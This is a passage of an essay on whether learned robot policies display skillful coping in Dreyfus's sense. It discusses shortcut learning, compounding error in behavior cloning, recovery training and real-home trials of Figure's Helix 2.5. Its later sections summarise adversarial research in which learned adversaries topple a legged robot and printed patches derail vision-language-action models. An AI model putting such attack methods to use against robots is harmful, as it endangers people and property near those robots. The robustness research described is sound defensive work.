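Suppose the demonstrator fetches a mug in half the recordings and a bowl in the other half. The choice carries one bit, and the instruction determines it, so I(d; e) = 1. If the chosen object always fills the view, R is also 1, and the instruction adds nothing. If the wrong object fills the view in a tenth of the recordings, equally often for mugs and bowls, the instruction adds about 0.47 bits. A network that already uses everything else in the data can then still reduce its errors by using the words.

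A different shortcut arises when the recordings never show a choice between actions. In successful demonstrations, the gripper closes on an object and then always lifts it, so nothing in the data teaches the network to check whether the gripper is holding anything before lifting. More successful demonstrations would not change this.

Liu and colleagues tested this reasoning on a real robot that had to put a named object into a named container. Each scene contained six objects and three containers, in arrangements that were not in the training data. They trained π0.5 on 500 or 1,000 ordinary demonstrations and compared it with versions trained on altered data. To alter the data, they inserted distracting objects into the wrist-camera images, wrote more specific instructions, and added segments of random movement and failed attempts, each labeled with what the robot actually did.

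| Training data | Task success (%) | Went for the distractor (%) | Lifted after an empty grasp (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 demonstrations | 42 | 68 | 82 |
| 1,000 demonstrations | 48 | 66 | 80 |
| 500, with altered data | 84 | 20 | 24 |
| 1,000, with altered data | 96 | 14 | 18 |

Doubling the ordinary demonstrations raised success a little, but the robot relied on shortcuts almost as much as before. With only 50 trials in each shortcut test, a two-point change could easily be chance. The altered data had an effect far too large to be chance, and just 125 demonstrations with the alterations matched the 48% success rate from 1,000 ordinary ones.

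The empty grasp is the failure most relevant to coping. Coping requires registering when one is off course, and an arm that closes on nothing and lifts anyway has not registered its error. But the arm did much better after training that included failures, so gaps in the earlier recordings caused much of its insensitivity. This improvement does not show that the arm could then go back and grasp the object. Liu and colleagues point out that relabelling cannot create a recovery that nobody recorded.

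A robot can also avoid distractions for the wrong reason. With the wrist camera removed, the arm went for the distractor only 12% of the time, but it selected the requested object in just 48% of trials, down from 88%. Liu and colleagues therefore devised a score that combines two quantities. M is how much the policy's movement changes when it should stay the same, and S is the share of a required change that it makes, both between 0 and 1:

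score = 2S(1 − M) / (S + 1 − M).

A policy that ignores its input has M = 0 but also S = 0, so it scores zero. Across 36 trained policies, the score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with avoiding shortcut failures, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For ordinary task success, the correlation was 0.31. In this experiment, then, fluent performance under familiar conditions was weak evidence that the robot was responding to what mattered.

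### Work in unfamiliar homes

The LIBERO tests all took place in simulation, and the hardware tests used a single type of arm with one fault at a time. This lets researchers identify which change caused a failure. But a real home differs from the training setup in many ways at once, and we can't tell from simulated success rates how well a robot will work there.

In September 2026, the American humanoid robot company Figure tested a model called Helix 2.5 in homes the robot had never been in. Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and was doing tasks in them "without any new training". PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a summary of Figure's write-up, explains that the company had already trained a separate policy for each of the three chores on data from other places, and had kept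 the toys, towels and bedding used in the tests out of that data.

Figure's criteria for success were strict:

- In the living room, the robot had to put all 13 to 15 scattered toys into a basket, with a limit of one minute per toy.
- For the laundry, it had to fold four towels and put them in a basket, with three minutes for each.
- For the bed, it had to place two pillows and both upper corners of the duvet at the head and spread the duvet flat, with a minute for each pillow and each side.

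The success rates include no partial credit, and a trial counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. Figure ran the same trials with a second set of policies that had the same design and chore training as Helix 2.5. The only difference was that Helix 2.5 had first trained on Index, the company's large collection of data on human behavior.

| Chore | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|
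| Folding towels | 12 of 140 | 87 of 140 |
| Tidying toys | 7 of 140 | 56 of 140 |
| Making the bed | 16 of 140 | 94 of 140 |
| Total | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives the lower total as 9%, but the counts come to 8.3%. The technology site 爱范儿 adds in *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) that the evaluation was blind.

Strict scoring makes both the failures and the improvement look larger than they would if each step were scored separately. Suppose a room has 14 toys and the robot has the same independent chance *p* of dealing with each one. It clears the room with probability *p*¹⁴, so a 40% success rate corresponds to a *p* of about 0.94, and a 5% success rate to about 0.81. Real toys are not independent, since one sofa can interfere with several pickups, but a robot can still fail to clear most rooms while handling the great majority of toys.

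According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, when a grasp or fold went wrong, the robot could also carry on by stepping back, changing its stance or walking round to the other side of the bed. That is closer to what Dreyfus meant by coping than a faultless run would be. The success rates don't measure how often these corrections worked.

极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that others in the industry deny that the model generalizes at all. That is hard to reconcile with 237 complete successes in unfamiliar homes with unfamiliar objects. Narrower doubts are reasonable, because Figure chose the chores, ran the trials itself, and did not test chores that the robot had never learned.

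The trials also don't measure brittleness directly, because a failure could be due to an odd bed frame, a dark room or the ordinary difficulty of the job. To measure it, Figure would have had to run the same policies in familiar homes and compare success rates. The nearest comparison is with the company's previous model, Helix 02, which learned from data collected at its test site. 爱范儿 reports that Helix 2.5, working in the 30 new homes, matched Helix 02's success rate with half as much data on the chores. Since the models differ, this comparison doesn't show how much either model's success rate drops in an unfamiliar home.

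Like π0 and π0.5, π0.7 (2026) comes from Physical Intelligence. It can follow varied instructions in unseen environments, including instructions for multi-stage jobs with kitchen appliances. It also transferred skills between robots, so one robot could fold laundry without training on that task. Its training prompts included generated images of how things should look after the next step. Dreyfus held that experts act without a picture of the goal, so π0.7 could be very adaptable and still be a poor example of coping as he described it.

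### Does more varied training help?

There is strong evidence that varied training helps. Liu and colleagues cite results for π0.5 on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated two-armed tasks. After training only in tidy scenes, the model succeeded 70.7% of the time in tidy scenes and 46.0% in scenes with random clutter, lighting, textures and table heights. Training in both kinds of scene raised these figures to 82.7% and 76.8%, so the gap shrank from about 25 points to 6. Varying the simulated conditions during training is called domain randomization. After this training, however, the cluttered scenes were no longer a new kind of situation for the model.

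Physical Intelligence instead left out parts of π0.5's training data. Without data from robots in many other environments, success under familiar conditions fell from 83% to 57%, and the rate at which the robot followed instructions under unfamiliar conditions fell from 94% to 33%. Removing the web data lowered the latter rate only to 80%. Leaving out data reduces both its quantity and its variety, so the two effects cannot be separated in these results. They are easier to separate in the test with 1,000 ordinary demonstrations, where the results suggest that variety matters more.

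Training on diverse data does not guarantee robustness, however. Fei and colleagues credit such data for the robustness of π0 and a related model, but in their own results π0 lost 87.6 points when the arm started in a new pose, more than any other model they tested. The training data has to include the kinds of change the robot will face. Cui and colleagues tested a version of OpenVLA-OFT with further training on the changes in LIBERO-Plus. Its average success with a moved camera was 0.787, up from the original's 0.590, but on miscalibration, which the camera could not show, it scored 0.663, no better than the original's 0.673.

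Helix 2.5 is some evidence that designers can remove failures without anticipating each one, which a critic might doubt. None of the three chores made up more than 1.90% of the Index data, yet training on Index raised success on all of them. The benefit apparently came from the wide range of human activity in the data and not from extra practice at folding towels, although Figure did not compare Index with an equally large but more uniform dataset.

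Figure also reports that more human data helps by a predictable amount. It trained four models on increasing amounts of Index, with the largest amount eight times the smallest, and the error in predicting the robot's next movement fell smoothly with each doubling. But 腾讯科技's account makes clear that the curve shows this error, not how many chores the robot completed. The error also falls when a network learns a shortcut more thoroughly, as long as the test recordings contain the same regularities as the training ones.

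## Why do small errors grow in policies copied from demonstrations?

A policy can predict a demonstrator's next movement accurately and still fail at the task. Its prediction error is averaged over situations that the demonstrator reached. When the robot works by itself, each movement determines what it sees next, and a slightly wrong movement may take it somewhere the demonstrator never went. The policy therefore creates its own distribution shift, so errors can compound even if nobody moves the camera or the furniture.

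### One slip in a thousand steps

Let ε be the probability that a cloned policy chooses a wrong action in a situation the expert would reach, and let T be the number of steps in the task. If mistakes had no after-effects, we would expect εT of them. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proves that the extra cost from mistakes can instead grow as εT² when a bad step costs at most 1.

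Suppose the cup-placing arm takes 100 steps, slips with probability 0.001 at each, and never gets back on course after a slip. Step t goes badly if the arm has slipped at or before t, which has probability 1 − 0.999ᵗ. Adding these probabilities for all 100 steps gives

(1 − 0.999¹) + (1 − 0.999²) + … + (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) ≈ 4.9.

We should expect about 5 bad steps, compared with 0.1 if each slip spoiled only its own step. A task of 200 steps would have about 19, nearly four times as many, consistent with the quadratic growth in the bound. About 90% of attempts contain no slip, and the rest lose about half their steps on average, so an arm like this would look fluent in most attempts and occasionally fail badly.

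The example is pessimistic because the arm never recovers. If it could correct a slip within two or three steps, the expected number of bad steps would stay well below 1.

### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

An expert's demonstrations contain few slips, so they give a policy little chance to learn what to do after one. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

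1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert which action would be right in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the training data, train again on everything, and repeat.

The number of extra bad steps is then at most uTε, where ε is the policy's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, and u is the most bad steps that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If an expert could always recover with five bad steps, the bound for the cup-placing arm would be 5 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.5 bad steps. If the cup has shattered, no expert can recover, so u may be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

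Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game whose track floats in space, the cloned policy kept falling off the track no matter how many laps the human expert drove. The laps were all very similar and did not show how to return from the edge. With DAgger, the policy stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training, each with one lap of new data.

In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The cloned policy often ended up pressed against an obstacle, where the expert had never been, and stayed there. Policies trained with DAgger got stuck too, but the expert then labeled those situations, and the policies learned to get free.

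Labeling every situation is laborious, and people struggle to say exactly how a robot should move without steering it. Later versions therefore let a person take control. In *InfraVLA* (2026), a paper on robot navigation, the policy drives the robot until it strays a set distance from the demonstrated path. A supervisor then brings it back, and the route back becomes training data.

### Is the growth inevitable?

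Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that behavior cloning can avoid quadratic growth without further help from the expert. They used a logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving a low probability to the action the expert took. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the policy applies the same rule at every step, the policy's shortfall in reward relative to the expert grows only linearly with the length of the task. If the total reward has a fixed maximum, the shortfall need not grow at all. Consistent with this, the clones in their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game did no worse on longer tasks.

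The guarantee depends on the policy matching the expert's actions exactly in most cases. That is feasible when the actions are button presses or chess moves, but a gripper's movement can differ from the demonstrator's by any fraction of a millimetre. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, point out that a policy may come extremely close to such an expert without ever matching it exactly. For robot arms, then, the important thing is what happens after small deviations occur.

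Suppose an arm makes a new 1 mm error at every step, and each step also multiplies the existing deviation by 0.9. The total stays below 10 mm, because at 10 mm each step would remove as much deviation as it added. If each step instead multiplies the deviation by 1.1, a single 1 mm error grows past 100 mm after 49 steps. With a new 1 mm error at every step, the total passes 100 mm after 26.

Engineers call the first case stable and the second unstable. The factor depends on both the physical system and whatever controls it. A marble in a bowl is stable without any control because it rolls back to the bottom. A broom balanced on someone's palm is stable only while the hand keeps moving to correct it.

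### Two systems that look the same

It seems reasonable to expect that a close copy of a stabilising expert will also be stabilising, at least if the system is as forgiving as a marble in a bowl. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that this is false in general. Their main result makes four assumptions:

- The system is stable both when left alone and when the expert controls it.
- The expert is smooth and deterministic, so similar situations lead to similar actions and nothing is left to chance.
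- The learner has only the expert's demonstrations. It has no model of the system's physics and cannot try out actions.
- The learned policy is also smooth and responds only to the current state. If it adds randomness, it adds the same amount in every state.

Under these assumptions, the error in use on some tasks of H steps is at least on the order of 1.05ᴴ times the achievable error on the demonstrations, up to a ceiling. Over 100 steps, 1.05ᴴ is about 130. Changing the training method doesn't help, because the result covers every method that produces a policy of this simple kind from demonstrations alone.

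The proof uses two systems that the learner cannot tell apart. Let y be a sideways deviation, z a deviation in another direction, and u and v the controller's pushes in those directions. One choice of numbers in the construction gives the following.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next y | 1.5y + 0.75z + u | −0.875y + 0.75z + u |
| Next z | −0.75y + v | v |
| Expert's push u | −1.5y − 0.75z | 0.875y − 0.75z |
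| Expert's push v | 0.75y | 0 |

Each expert brings both deviations to zero in one step. But in the demonstrations from this part of the task, y is always zero, so the recordings contain only u = −0.75z and v = 0, which are the same for both systems.

A smooth policy that copies this behavior will respond to small deviations roughly as u = ay − 0.75z, where the demonstrations do not determine the number a. Each step then multiplies the sideways deviation by 1.5 + a in system 1 and by −0.875 + a in system 2. The deviation shrinks in system 1 only if a is between −2.5 and −0.5, and in system 2 only if a is between −0.125 and 1.875, so no value of a works for both. The best compromise, a = −0.3125, makes deviations grow by a factor of 1.1875 per step in either system, so 1 mm becomes more than 100 mm in 27 steps.

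Doing nothing would have been safe in system 1, because a sideways deviation changes z, and z then pulls the deviation back. The expert cancels the influence of z and corrects sideways deviations itself. The clone copies the cancelling but has no way to learn the correction, so nothing pulls its sideways deviations back.

The argument also requires a first sideways error. To produce this error, Simchowitz and colleagues add another region where the expert follows a curved rule that a finite number of demonstrations cannot determine exactly. The clone makes a small mistake there and arrives with y slightly different from zero.

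Simchowitz and colleagues then trained policies on a simulated version of the construction. As training went on, the ordinary clone's error on unseen demonstrations fell while its error in use rose. Random pushes and no pushes at all both did worse at first, but their errors did not accumulate, and they eventually outperformed every learned policy. The system was designed to be hard, so the experiment doesn't show how common the problem is. Foster and colleagues' walker also had continuous actions, but its clones did no worse on longer tasks.

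One of several ways to avoid this result is to use well-spread demonstrations, which vary smoothly over the states around the usual path as well as along it. Ordinary behavior cloning then avoids exponential error growth. In the example, y would sometimes differ from zero, so the recordings would include the expert's sideways correction.

A less simple policy may also avoid this growth in errors. Suppose the recordings don't show whether a push to the left or to the right would cancel a deviation. A policy could choose a direction at random. A correct guess removes the deviation and a wrong one enlarges it, but the chance of guessing wrong ten times in a row is less than one in a thousand. Diffusion policies, which produce a movement by gradually removing noise from a random one, can vary their randomness with the situation in this way. They did better than the ordinary clone in the experiment,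 and executing several actions at a time helped further. A policy with memory could act more intelligently by checking what its last push did and adjusting the next one.

These tricks can fail when the system, like the broom, is unstable without control. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that for such systems there are tasks on which every method that learns only from the expert's demonstrations fails, even if the policy has memory and uses randomness. On those tasks the error can double at every step. Demonstrations that cover more than a narrow path would still help.

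### Reacting less often and demonstrating under disturbance

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) explains why executing movements in chunks, without new sensor readings in between, can prevent compounding error. If the system is stable by itself, deviations shrink while the chunk runs, and the policy has fewer chances to amplify them.

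For example, suppose a badly judged reaction doubles the deviation every time the policy takes in a new reading, while each step of movement multiplies it by 0.9. With one step per reading, the deviation is multiplied by 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 each time, so it grows. With eight steps per reading, it is multiplied by 2 × 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.86, so it shrinks. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for suitable policies in stable systems, a long enough chunk of steps keeps the error in use within a constant multiple of the error on demonstrations, however long the task. The robot has to execute the chunk, because predicting eight movements and performing only the first does not have this effect.

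In a simulated tool-hanging task, executing slightly longer chunks of actions greatly improved success. Doing the same severely hurt performance on HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal that is unstable without constant feedback. Robot arms often resemble the first case, because the policy only sets target gripper positions and a fast conventional controller drives the motors towards them.

The learned part of the robot becomes more reliable by responding less often to what is happening, which is odd if the aim is skillful coping. The conventional controller continuously corrects deviations, but only from the position the policy specified. If the cup slides away, that controller will still move the gripper accurately to where the cup was.

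Zhang and colleagues' other remedy changes the demonstrations. While the expert performs the task, small random disturbances alter the commands that reach the robot, but the recording keeps the commands the expert intended. The expert therefore has to keep correcting the robot's motion, and the policy can learn these corrections. About half the demonstrations remain undisturbed so that the policy also learns the normal path.

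Adding random disturbances during the demonstrations works even in systems that are stable only under the expert's control, provided that the expert, the policy and the system are smooth enough. The policy's error in use then grows at most in proportion to the length of the task. The disturbances grow most in the same directions as the policy's own errors would, so the demonstrations best cover the directions where errors are most dangerous. In the HalfCheetah tests, the method performed about as well as DAgger without anyone observing the learner's mistakes. But the experts in those tests were trained policies rather than people, and Zhang and colleagues warn that uniform random disturbances may not suit robots doing very dexterous work.

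### Does a clone inherit the expert's grip?

Compounding error is a specific reason to doubt that a clone acquires maximal grip, the tendency of Dreyfus's tennis player to sense and correct a swing that is going wrong. Experts make most of their corrections while a deviation is still small, and they rarely get into serious trouble. Recordings of a very good demonstrator may therefore contain almost nothing about how to recover from serious trouble, as happened with the kart and Mario.

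In the two-systems proof, the experts respond to a sideways deviation in opposite ways, yet their recordings are identical, so the recordings do not show how either expert corrects it. A policy that copies the recorded movements perfectly may therefore correct deviations in the right way, the wrong way or not at all.

This supports the critic better than some of the failures under changed conditions. The saucer, the camera and the lighting are all as they were in training, and the arm fails because of its own error, so a defender cannot say that the arm was outside its domain. In Shepherd's terms, this would be a failure of even narrow control.

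A controller can be stable without having grip. Stability means that disturbed and undisturbed movements come back together, whereas grip means approaching the best relation to the situation. The two look similar in Freeman's model of the brain, where activity runs downhill into a valley as a marble runs to the bottom of a bowl, but a real marble does this without sensing anything. Similarly, an arm that always returns to the left edge of the camera's picture is stable, yet it will miss a saucer that someone has moved to the right. Runaway errors therefore count against grip, but their absence does not establish it.

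### Can recovery be learned?

One reply is that cloned policies fail to recover from errors because their training data lack recoveries, which engineers can add. Recoveries are indeed scarce in at least one large collection of robot demonstrations, DROID, where *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found them in only 3.68% of episodes. *RaC* also reports that the best specialized policies hang a T-shirt successfully only about 75% of the time, even after more than 5,000 demonstrations.

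Their method starts with a policy copied from demonstrations in the usual way. When the policy seems about to fail, a person takes over, moves the robot back to a familiar position, and then completes that part of the task. Moving back undoes some progress, so an efficient expert would seldom demonstrate it. But returning to a good starting point is easier to learn than finishing the task, because it allows more variation. A shirt, for example, can lie on a table in many acceptable ways but hang properly on a hanger in very few.

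Once a robot can return reliably, it can try again. If each attempt independently has a 60% chance of success, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. On shirt hanging, lid sealing and takeout-box packing, the method outperformed earlier ones with a tenth of the data. The trained policies also succeeded more often when they made more recovery movements. Hu and colleagues left the imitation objective unchanged, so these results are good evidence that the problem was in the demonstrations.

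A robot can also learn from its own attempts. Physical Intelligence trained π∗0.6 (2025) on the robot's own experience as well as on human corrections. A second network estimates how well the task is going, and training uses these estimates to mark actions that turned out better than expected and steer the policy towards them. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts this procedure to a humanoid robot for shops. It restarts each round of training from the original network, because errors can build up if training continues from the latest version. Both methods come closer than plain cloning to the intentional arc, in which past results change later responses, but the changes happen between rounds of training and not while the robot is attempting a task.

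Policies trained on ordinary demonstrations still rarely recover from errors. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) trained four policies for a cheap tabletop arm with 100 demonstrations per task. They ran each policy 20 times on each of four tasks and counted how often it resumed progress after something went wrong.

| Policy | Tasks completed (%) | Recoveries |
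|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 56 | 8 of 26 |
| Wall-X | 51 | 8 of 39 |
| ACT | 34 | 2 of 31 |
| SmolVLA | 33 | 1 of 31 |

For every policy, more than 90% of failed trials included repeated movements that made no progress. ACT, the only one of the four without pretraining on images and language, also misjudged the situation in 52 of its 53 failures, for instance by carrying on after an empty grasp. π0.5 did so in 16 of 35. Even π0.5 recovered unevenly, in 6 of 12 chances when packing snacks and 0 of 8 when sorting blocks by color. The counts are small and the arm's motors are imprecise, but the policies don't appear to have a general tendency to detect and reduce deviations.

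Several newer systems add recovery as a separate component:

- *CARE* (2026) collects failures from 100 trial runs, models how far the robot strayed at each stage, and generates corrective demonstrations for similar deviations. A separate geometric monitor decides when the policy should receive a corrective instruction.
- *ReCoVLA* (2026) uses a vision-language model to diagnose what went wrong and select a recovery. Adding recovery to π0.5 raised its two average scores in simulation from 0.37 to 0.67 and from 0.56 to 0.83. If the diagnosis is incomplete, the system does not attempt a recovery.

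The whole robot recovers better in such systems, but the monitor detects the trouble, not the learned policy. This counts against the claim that the policy copes, but not against the claim that the whole robot does, since the monitor is as much a part of the robot as the cameras are. Even then, diagnosing a failure and choosing a remedy seems closer to the deliberation that Dreyfus thought begins when coping is blocked than to a tennis player's mid-swing adjustment. Hu and colleagues' policies are better candidates for grip, because the same network that performs the task also backs out when something goes wrong.

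A critic might still say that the robot has only memorised a list of remedies, and some failures do seem to need a specific remedy. *FLARE* (2026) separates errors that the robot can fix by trying again from those that need a different skill, such as standing a toppled cup upright before reaching for it. In *Recova* (2026), a person demonstrates a solution whenever the robot has no suitable recovery, and the robot gains more recoveries as new failures occur.

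The list doesn't need an entry for every possible error, though. Returning to a familiar position helps after many different mistakes, and a smooth policy that has learned to correct a 1 cm deviation will often correct one of 1.2 cm as well. To find out how far this extends, a tester could train an arm to recover only from sideways knocks, then rotate the cup, push it away or pull it from the gripper. An arm that had memorised remedies would keep making its sideways correction, but if it turned its gripper to meet the cup, its behaviour would be much closer to the skillful coping Dreyfus described.

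## What do adversarial perturbations show about a controller?

Rotating a cup or pulling it from the gripper would test an arm's recovery, but only from mishaps that the tester thought of. A tester can instead have a computer search for disturbances that make the policy fail. Such searches often find adversarial perturbations that look harmless. One of them made a robot fall over on a level floor, although its controller had performed well in a competition in underground tunnels. A critic would say this shows that the controller moves fluently without genuine skill, but a defender can reply that no performer withstands every disturbance that a deliberate search can find.

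### Why search finds what random tests miss

Random tests measure how often a controller fails under typical disturbances. If a robot stays upright through 1,000 independent random pushes, we can be 95% confident that it falls in fewer than about 0.3% of such trials. Let S(d) be the probability that the robot stays upright under disturbance d. Random tests estimate the average of S(d). An adversarial search looks for the minimum, which can be 0 even when the average is 0.9999.

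The worst disturbances are often sequences, which are hard to find by chance. Suppose a robot falls only after ten successive pushes, each in the right one of eight directions. A random sequence of ten pushes has about a one in a billion (1 in 8¹⁰) chance of making it fall. A person who could see the robot sway after each push would need far fewer attempts, because each push could add to the effect of the last. Small pushes raise a swing in the same way if they are well timed, but randomly timed pushes mostly cancel out.

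### Making a walking robot fall

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) searched for such sequences at ETH Zurich, using the four-legged robot ANYmal and controllers that had learned to walk by reinforcement learning in simulation.

They started with a simple policy that sensed the robot's own body but not the terrain. The simulated robot walked forward on flat ground at 0.4 metres per second while forces of up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis pushed its body. A hundred newtons is roughly the weight of a 10 kg bag. Shi and colleagues applied four standard tests:

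- a constant random push
- random pushes that changed every two seconds
- pushes of maximum strength in random directions, again changing every two seconds
- a single blow lasting 0.2 seconds

None of these pushes caused a fall in 1,000 trials. The researchers then trained an adversary, a second policy that chose each push according to what the robot was doing. Under the same force limits, the adversary made the robot fall every time.

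The comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit of searching, because the adversary could also change its pushes much faster than the standard tests did. A contest with people was more even in this respect. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to push the simulated robot over with joysticks, which also let them alter its sideways and turning commands. Only three succeeded, and the robot lasted between 4.0 and 11.5 seconds on average against them. It lasted 1.38 seconds against an adversary that could change its output only five times a second and, like the volunteers, had no readings from the robot's joints. The volunteers might have done better with more practice, but the result suggests that knowledgeable people can easily miss a serious weakness when they test a robot by hand.

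The other controller was much more capable. It sensed the terrain, kept a memory of recent readings, and had run on a robot in the Subterranean Challenge, an underground competition held by the American defence research agency DARPA. It rarely failed in the field. The adversary made small changes to the commands for speed and turning, and added errors to the robot's estimate of its own orientation. The robot kept walking when these errors were limited to 2 degrees, but when the limit was 3 degrees, it toppled on flat ground in simulation and in reality. In the real test, the testers stopped it just before it hit the floor.

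The robot's own orientation estimate was at times wrong by almost 3 degrees during an ordinary walk across a flat indoor floor, and such errors grow on slippery or uneven ground. The 3-degree errors in the attack were unusual in their timing and their combination with awkward commands. Shi and colleagues also tested altered commands, orientation errors and small forces on the feet separately. Within the chosen limits, none of the three could make the robot fall alone, but any two together could. Tests that introduce one fault at a time, like the hardware tests on robot arms, would have missed this weakness.

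Controllers that learn nothing from data can fail in the same way. Shi and colleagues also used the same kinds of command changes and orientation errors to topple a simulated robot whose controller calculated its movements from equations describing the robot's body. A critic who wants to show that learned controllers in particular cannot cope therefore needs more evidence than the fact that an adversary can defeat them.

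### What retraining changed

Shi and colleagues trained the DARPA policy further in simulation, replacing random disturbances with the adversary with 5% probability. They then trained new adversaries against the retrained policy. It withstood these attacks even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees, and on the real robot it also withstood extra disturbances from the operator.

Retraining hardly changed the policy's ordinary walking. On each of four kinds of terrain, the average error in following the commanded speed changed by less than 0.01 metres per second. The retrained policy was also much more robust on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the original quickly lost its balance, even though these conditions had nothing to do with false readings. Shi and colleagues don't mention giving the original policy an equal amount of further ordinary training, so some of this improvement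 could come from extra practice. They also acknowledge that their method isn't guaranteed to find every weakness.

Shi and colleagues trained one policy with random pushes of up to 100 newtons, a form of domain randomization, and another without them. The first could survive stronger pushes, but an adversary with the same 100-newton limit still made it fall. After further training against an adversary, the first policy became the most robust of those they compared.

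Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, give one reason for this. Domain randomization treats all the variations alike, so conditions that are rare but harmful have little influence on training. They propose giving more weight to simulated conditions in which the policy does badly. If the conditions start out equally weighted, and the policy earns a total reward Jₖ in condition k, the new weight is

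wₖ = exp(−ηJₖ) / Σⱼ exp(−ηJⱼ).

Suppose a robot earns 10 on concrete, 9 on carpet and 2 on ice. When η is 0, each floor has a weight of one third. Raising η to 0.2 changes the weights to about 14%, 17% and 69%, so training concentrates on ice. Raising η too far would make the robot too cautious on concrete, because it would be trained mostly for ice. *Keep on Going* (2025), a paper on humanoid robots, addresses the same danger with a method that disturbs the robot only in states where it is vulnerable. Randomized conditions significantly lowered the success rate of a comparison policy but had no effect on that of a policy trained with this method.

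Training against an adversary can also leave gaps. In another of Shi and colleagues' experiments, a simple policy had trained only with pushes from roughly in front and behind, and an adversary toppled it by pushing it to the left. Retraining made it more resistant to leftward pushes, but it remained weak against rightward ones, which a second adversary exploited. It resisted both only after another round of retraining. The robot's left and right legs are close to mirror images, but the policy had evidently not learned that whatever helps on one side should help on the other with the directions reversed.

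### Printed patterns that disrupt robot arms

Vision-language-action models depend on cameras, so researchers have looked for pictures that disrupt them. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested a printed pattern, 18 centimetres square, in the workspace of a real arm. The arm ran OpenVLA, a widely studied model, and attempted each of two tasks 50 times with the pattern and 50 times without it. With the pattern present, success at putting a bottle into a pot fell from 72% to 12%, and success at moving a toy tiger between bowls fell from 58% to 8%.

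The printed square is large enough to see easily, but it still tests brittleness because it is irrelevant to the task. It doesn't block the arm's path or change the bottle. Any new object in view might distract the policy a little, so a harmless picture is needed for comparison to show how much of the loss was due to this particular pattern. Wang and colleagues' real trials didn't include one. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) did, in simulated tests of OpenVLA. The failure rate was 23.5% with no picture, 39.5% with a harmless one, and 100% with the most effective picture from their search.

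*One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the same comparison for five policies. Each policy attempted 400 simulated episodes in each condition, with the pattern under one of the objects the policy had to handle. The table gives average success rates.

| Policy | No pattern (%) | Random pattern (%) | Pattern found by search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.50 | 62.25 | 32.50 |
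| LaWAM | 99.00 | 92.25 | 36.75 |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.50 | 86.00 | 38.75 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25 | 87.50 | 50.00 |
| π0 | 93.00 | 76.25 | 26.00 |

A random pattern did some harm to every policy and a great deal to FastWAM, but the pattern found by search did far more. The search used only FastWAM, yet the other four policies also failed when shown the pattern, so the weakness cannot be peculiar to one network.

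How well a pattern transfers seems to depend on how closely the models are related. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used one version of OpenVLA to find a pattern, then tested it in simulation on versions of OpenVLA-OFT, which is built on OpenVLA. The pattern lowered the average success rate of a version trained on all four groups of tasks from 98.25% to 5.75%. For versions each trained on one group, the average fell only from 97% to 43.5%.

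These failures can also be selective. In six tasks that involved two objects, Liu, Lin and colleagues put the pattern under the second object. The five policies then failed in 293 of 300 episodes, but in 265 of those failures the robot had already finished handling the first object. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, arms sometimes briefly tried to recover before going off course again. Short, tightly constrained tasks were the hardest to disrupt, apparently because an arm could correct a small deviation and finish before errors built up.

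### Did the policy ever grasp the task?

Retraining makes it hard to believe that the original policy had no grasp of walking at all. A critic may make a version of this claim, arguing that a robot never grasped how to balance if it falls over because its sense of upright is 3 degrees out, and that the adversary merely exposed this. But the retrained policy, with the same body and sensors, walked in almost the same way as the original. If only the retrained policy had any grasp of walking, it would be odd for the two to perform so similarly on ordinary terrain.

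However, retraining also shows that errors in the readings don't excuse the original policy's failure. On Sosa's account, unsuitable conditions can excuse a failure, and orientation errors of 3 degrees would be unsuitable if they left too little information for any controller to balance. But the retrained policy stayed up with larger errors, so the readings did contain enough information, and the original policy's failure to use it was a real defect in how it balanced.

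In the one-sided experiment, a policy learned to resist leftward pushes but still fell when pushed to the right. This suggests the defect may be that it learned something closer to a way to handle particular pushes than a general ability to regain its balance. The result is the study's best evidence against maximal grip, which should respond to a loss of balance whatever caused it, but the policy was simple and its training was deliberately narrow. When the DARPA policy learned to resist false readings and awkward commands, it also balanced better on a wet board and a mattress, as we would expect if its general ability had improved.

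The results on printed patterns are harder to interpret. A robot that handles one object correctly and then fails at the next has not lost its skill altogether. But it may have succeeded with the first object by relying on a shortcut, such as the object's usual position, and the success rates cannot rule this out.

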